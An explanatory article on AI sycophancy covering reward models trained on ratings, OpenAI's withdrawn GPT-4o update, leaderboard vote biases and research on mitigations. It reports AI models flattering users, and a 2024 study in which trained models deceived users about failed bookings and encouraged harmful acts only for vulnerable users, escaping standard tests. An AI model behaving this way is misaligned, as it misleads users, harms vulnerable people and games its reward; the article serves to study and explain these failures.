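Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT can ask people which of two answers is better, or give them a thumbs-up button, instead of guessing from clicks whether they liked an answer. These ratings resemble the survey labels that YouTube and Meta added to their feeds. But a rating records whether someone approved of an answer when they read it, while developers want answers that are accurate and useful. One result of this difference is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

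### How ratings become training

An assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Developers usually show it examples of good answers, and then train it on ratings:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Some are paid raters and others are ordinary users.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives any answer a number, called the reward.
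3. The assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

For step 2, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the formula gives the flattering answer a reward about 0.4 higher. Step 3 then moves the assistant towards flattery for everyone, including people who, like the other 40% of raters, prefer candour.

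A reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has time to read. According to LMArena, which runs a public ranking of language models, developers tune most models with a reward model or an AI judge that approximates human preference.

A reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would still favour a wrong answer that readers liked. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved the judgements of AI evaluators but not those of crowd workers, who may not have known which answers were wrong. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples introduced a significant preference for a particular format even though they made up less than 1% of the data.

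User approval is a good label when the user can judge the answer by reading it, as with a request for a politer version of an email. It is a poor label when people ask because they don't know the answer, or when the consequences come later, as with advice about a tax return or a quarrel.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

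OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

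Invented figures show how an added signal can change which answer wins.

| | Main reward | Thumbs-up reward | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the thumbs-up signal has more than 40% of the weight, even though each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights of its signals.

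It is also unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of its training. The second account gave the new signal as one example among several changes, which also included a change to how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately.

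OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the launch tests measured. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later said that this "was the wrong call".

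The user trial could hardly have settled the matter, because it tested whether people approved of a model that OpenAI had just trained to win approval. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Facebook had made a similar mistake when it refused to launch corrections that noticeably reduced comments and reshares.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model. Users' complaints helped expose the problem, which their ratings had helped create. Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer but can complain about how an assistant behaves over a whole weekend, so they can sincerely do both.

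OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and a choice of personalities. Finally, it promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. This weighting should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with bad advice if users never find out it was bad.

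### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some described the old model as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had already withdrawn the extremely flattering April version of GPT-4o, so these users weren't necessarily asking for that much flattery.

They wrote to the company to ask for GPT-4o back after they had lost it, so their request is hard to dismiss as an impulse and is good evidence that they wanted the model. It is weaker evidence about users in general, because people who were happy with the change had no reason to write.

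It also doesn't show that GPT-4o gave them better advice. A user may know how a conversation made them feel and still be a poor judge of whether its content was right. These users may not have met Hausman's condition of being well informed, because someone who has heard only an assistant's encouraging account of a dispute can't easily tell what it left out.

A company that refused such a request would override its customers' considered wishes, which is a real drawback. But the request combines several things that a developer could separate, such as a warm tone, familiar habits and agreement with the user. Asking people which of these they missed would have been more informative than counting how many wanted the model back.

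### Training on simulated approval

Months before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when thumbs ratings are the main training signal. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

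They created four situations in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

| Situation | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs | The model encouraged them |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | The model said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to put the user off the trip |
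| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The model left out the risks, and more users went ahead |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | The model agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues also tested a mixed population, since all users of a therapy chatbot would be unlikely to reward harmful encouragement. Background notes described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only those users rewarded harmful answers. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour with them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect also appeared when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

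This kind of failure is hard to see in averages. If a model gave harmful answers in 90% of its conversations with that 2% (an invented rate), a reviewer reading a random sample would find harm in only 1.8% of conversations. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking case, though, the model stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to notice.

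The researchers designed the simulated users to approve of bad answers, so the study can't show how often real people do. The models are also small by today's standards, and companies combine approval with other rewards, as OpenAI did. But the study does show that models can learn in training to find and exploit a weakness in the ratings of very few people, so high average satisfaction doesn't rule out serious harm to some users.

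### Advice about personal conflicts

The best evidence about real people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by models, on average |
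|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Reddit posts about a conflict in which readers judged the author to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | No figure | 47% |

For the general requests, the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) drew its comparison from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. The figure for the Reddit conflicts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned.

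According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This is probably a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of the three results, (48 + 51 + 47) ÷ 3 = 48.7, and a percentage increase from a rate of zero is undefined. If so, models affirmed users in about 87% of the general requests.

These rates also leave out answers that took no clear side. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, or 22%. It affirmed 47% of those, so it explicitly approved of roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements. That is still worrying, because the statements include forging a supervisor's signature.

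Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit conflict and read one reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm users about as often as commercial models did or to disapprove. The table shows the effect of affirmation, in points on seven-point scales.

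| | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Among people discussing their own conflicts, affirmation increased their belief that they were right by 25% and reduced their willingness to apologise or make amends by 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

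A developer who trained a model on the quality ratings would therefore reward the advice that left people less willing to reconcile. Training on retention would reward that advice too. In both the first experiment and the live chat, participants who received affirmation were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Meta chose its survey question about videos partly because the answers predicted return visits, and choosing a label that way here would select for sycophancy.

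In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but its advice influenced them just as much. Participants often described affirming advice as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict knew who had been right. Some participants who became surer of themselves may have had good reason, and an apology isn't always the best outcome. The study also measured only what people intended to do after one conversation and didn't track what they did later.

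Someone upset about a quarrel may reasonably want comfort more than a verdict. The first experiment suggests that an assistant could offer comfort without taking the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but whether the replies were warm or machine-like had no significant effect on either.

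### Rankings built on votes

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, also uses approval to compare models publicly. Anyone can enter a prompt and vote between answers from two unnamed models. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), the site's researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested how far style affected the votes. They added measures of length and formatting to the formula, so that each style feature got its own score. They divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

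Length mattered most. After the researchers adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The adjustment may overcorrect, because the content that makes an answer longer, such as an explanation of each step in a calculation, sometimes also makes it better.

A later analysis by the site, now called Arena, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 100 points. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These win rates are not adjusted for model quality, so positive answers could have won partly because better models give more of them.

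In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena's ranking. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The model fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for style, tone and emojis. Mark Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower. He concluded that Meta should rely mainly on what people say they want from its products and on their "revealed preferences", as quoted by Willison. Those measures would also favor flattering answers if people like being flattered.

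In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism. They analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies tested many private versions and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

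Choosing the highest of many scores biases the result upward, because the top score is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with simulations, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes, and said that even this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

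The two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena simulated identical submissions, according to its note *Feedback on Figure 7*. The scores of identical models differ only by luck, which averages out as new votes come in. Real versions also differ in how much voters like them, and that difference remains however many votes are collected. Two identical models entered by Singh and colleagues scored 1,052 and 1,069, which is within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

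Arena argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true to the extent that votes measure quality. If voters prefer long and cheerful answers, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to choose one that gives such answers, and collecting more votes will not reveal the mistake.

Access to the site's data could have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its results correlate closely with Arena's.

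Arena said it would explicitly allow every company to test several versions, and would mark some scores as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Willison thought Arena's first response avoided the main point, that companies could hide their poor scores.

### Sycophancy in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of sycophancy in conversations where people asked its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, praised in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison.

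These figures can't be compared directly with the rates of around 50% that Cheng and colleagues found. Anthropic examined ordinary conversations, most of which give an assistant little to object to, while Cheng and colleagues chose many prompts in which the user had done something wrong. Anthropic also designed the classifier it used to evaluate its own product. The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the overall rate, and they suggest that sycophancy is most common where nobody can check the answer.

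OpenAI changed its description of a good answer on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company describes faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

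This is much closer to the attribute than a thumbs-up is. But the Spec states aims, and OpenAI still needs to measure whether an answer helped a person pursue what matters to them. The company acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the new version and said it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the document similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. The earlier Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update.

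A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what a user wants. This could help an assistant take into account that someone asking for quick reassurance asked for honest criticism last week. It could also repeat the mistake, made with feeds, of treating past behaviour as proof of what people want. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

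Researchers have made more progress on sycophancy about facts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten faults in small models. The researchers defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, and tried to reduce it in Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores.

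The design made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single proxy. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests, by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined each method's shares of the possible improvement on the tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved half the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more test hidden from the agents.

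For all ten faults, including sycophancy, the leading method improved the model's result on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. When the agents had only one test to improve, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. In separate runs, agents reduced all ten faults together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

These results show that developers can train a model to disagree with users when there is a correct answer to compare with. If a user insists that Nice is the capital of France, for example, a test can record whether the model's reply corrects this. Most of the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied have no correct answer, so a developer who wants better advice about them still has to decide whose judgement to use as the label.
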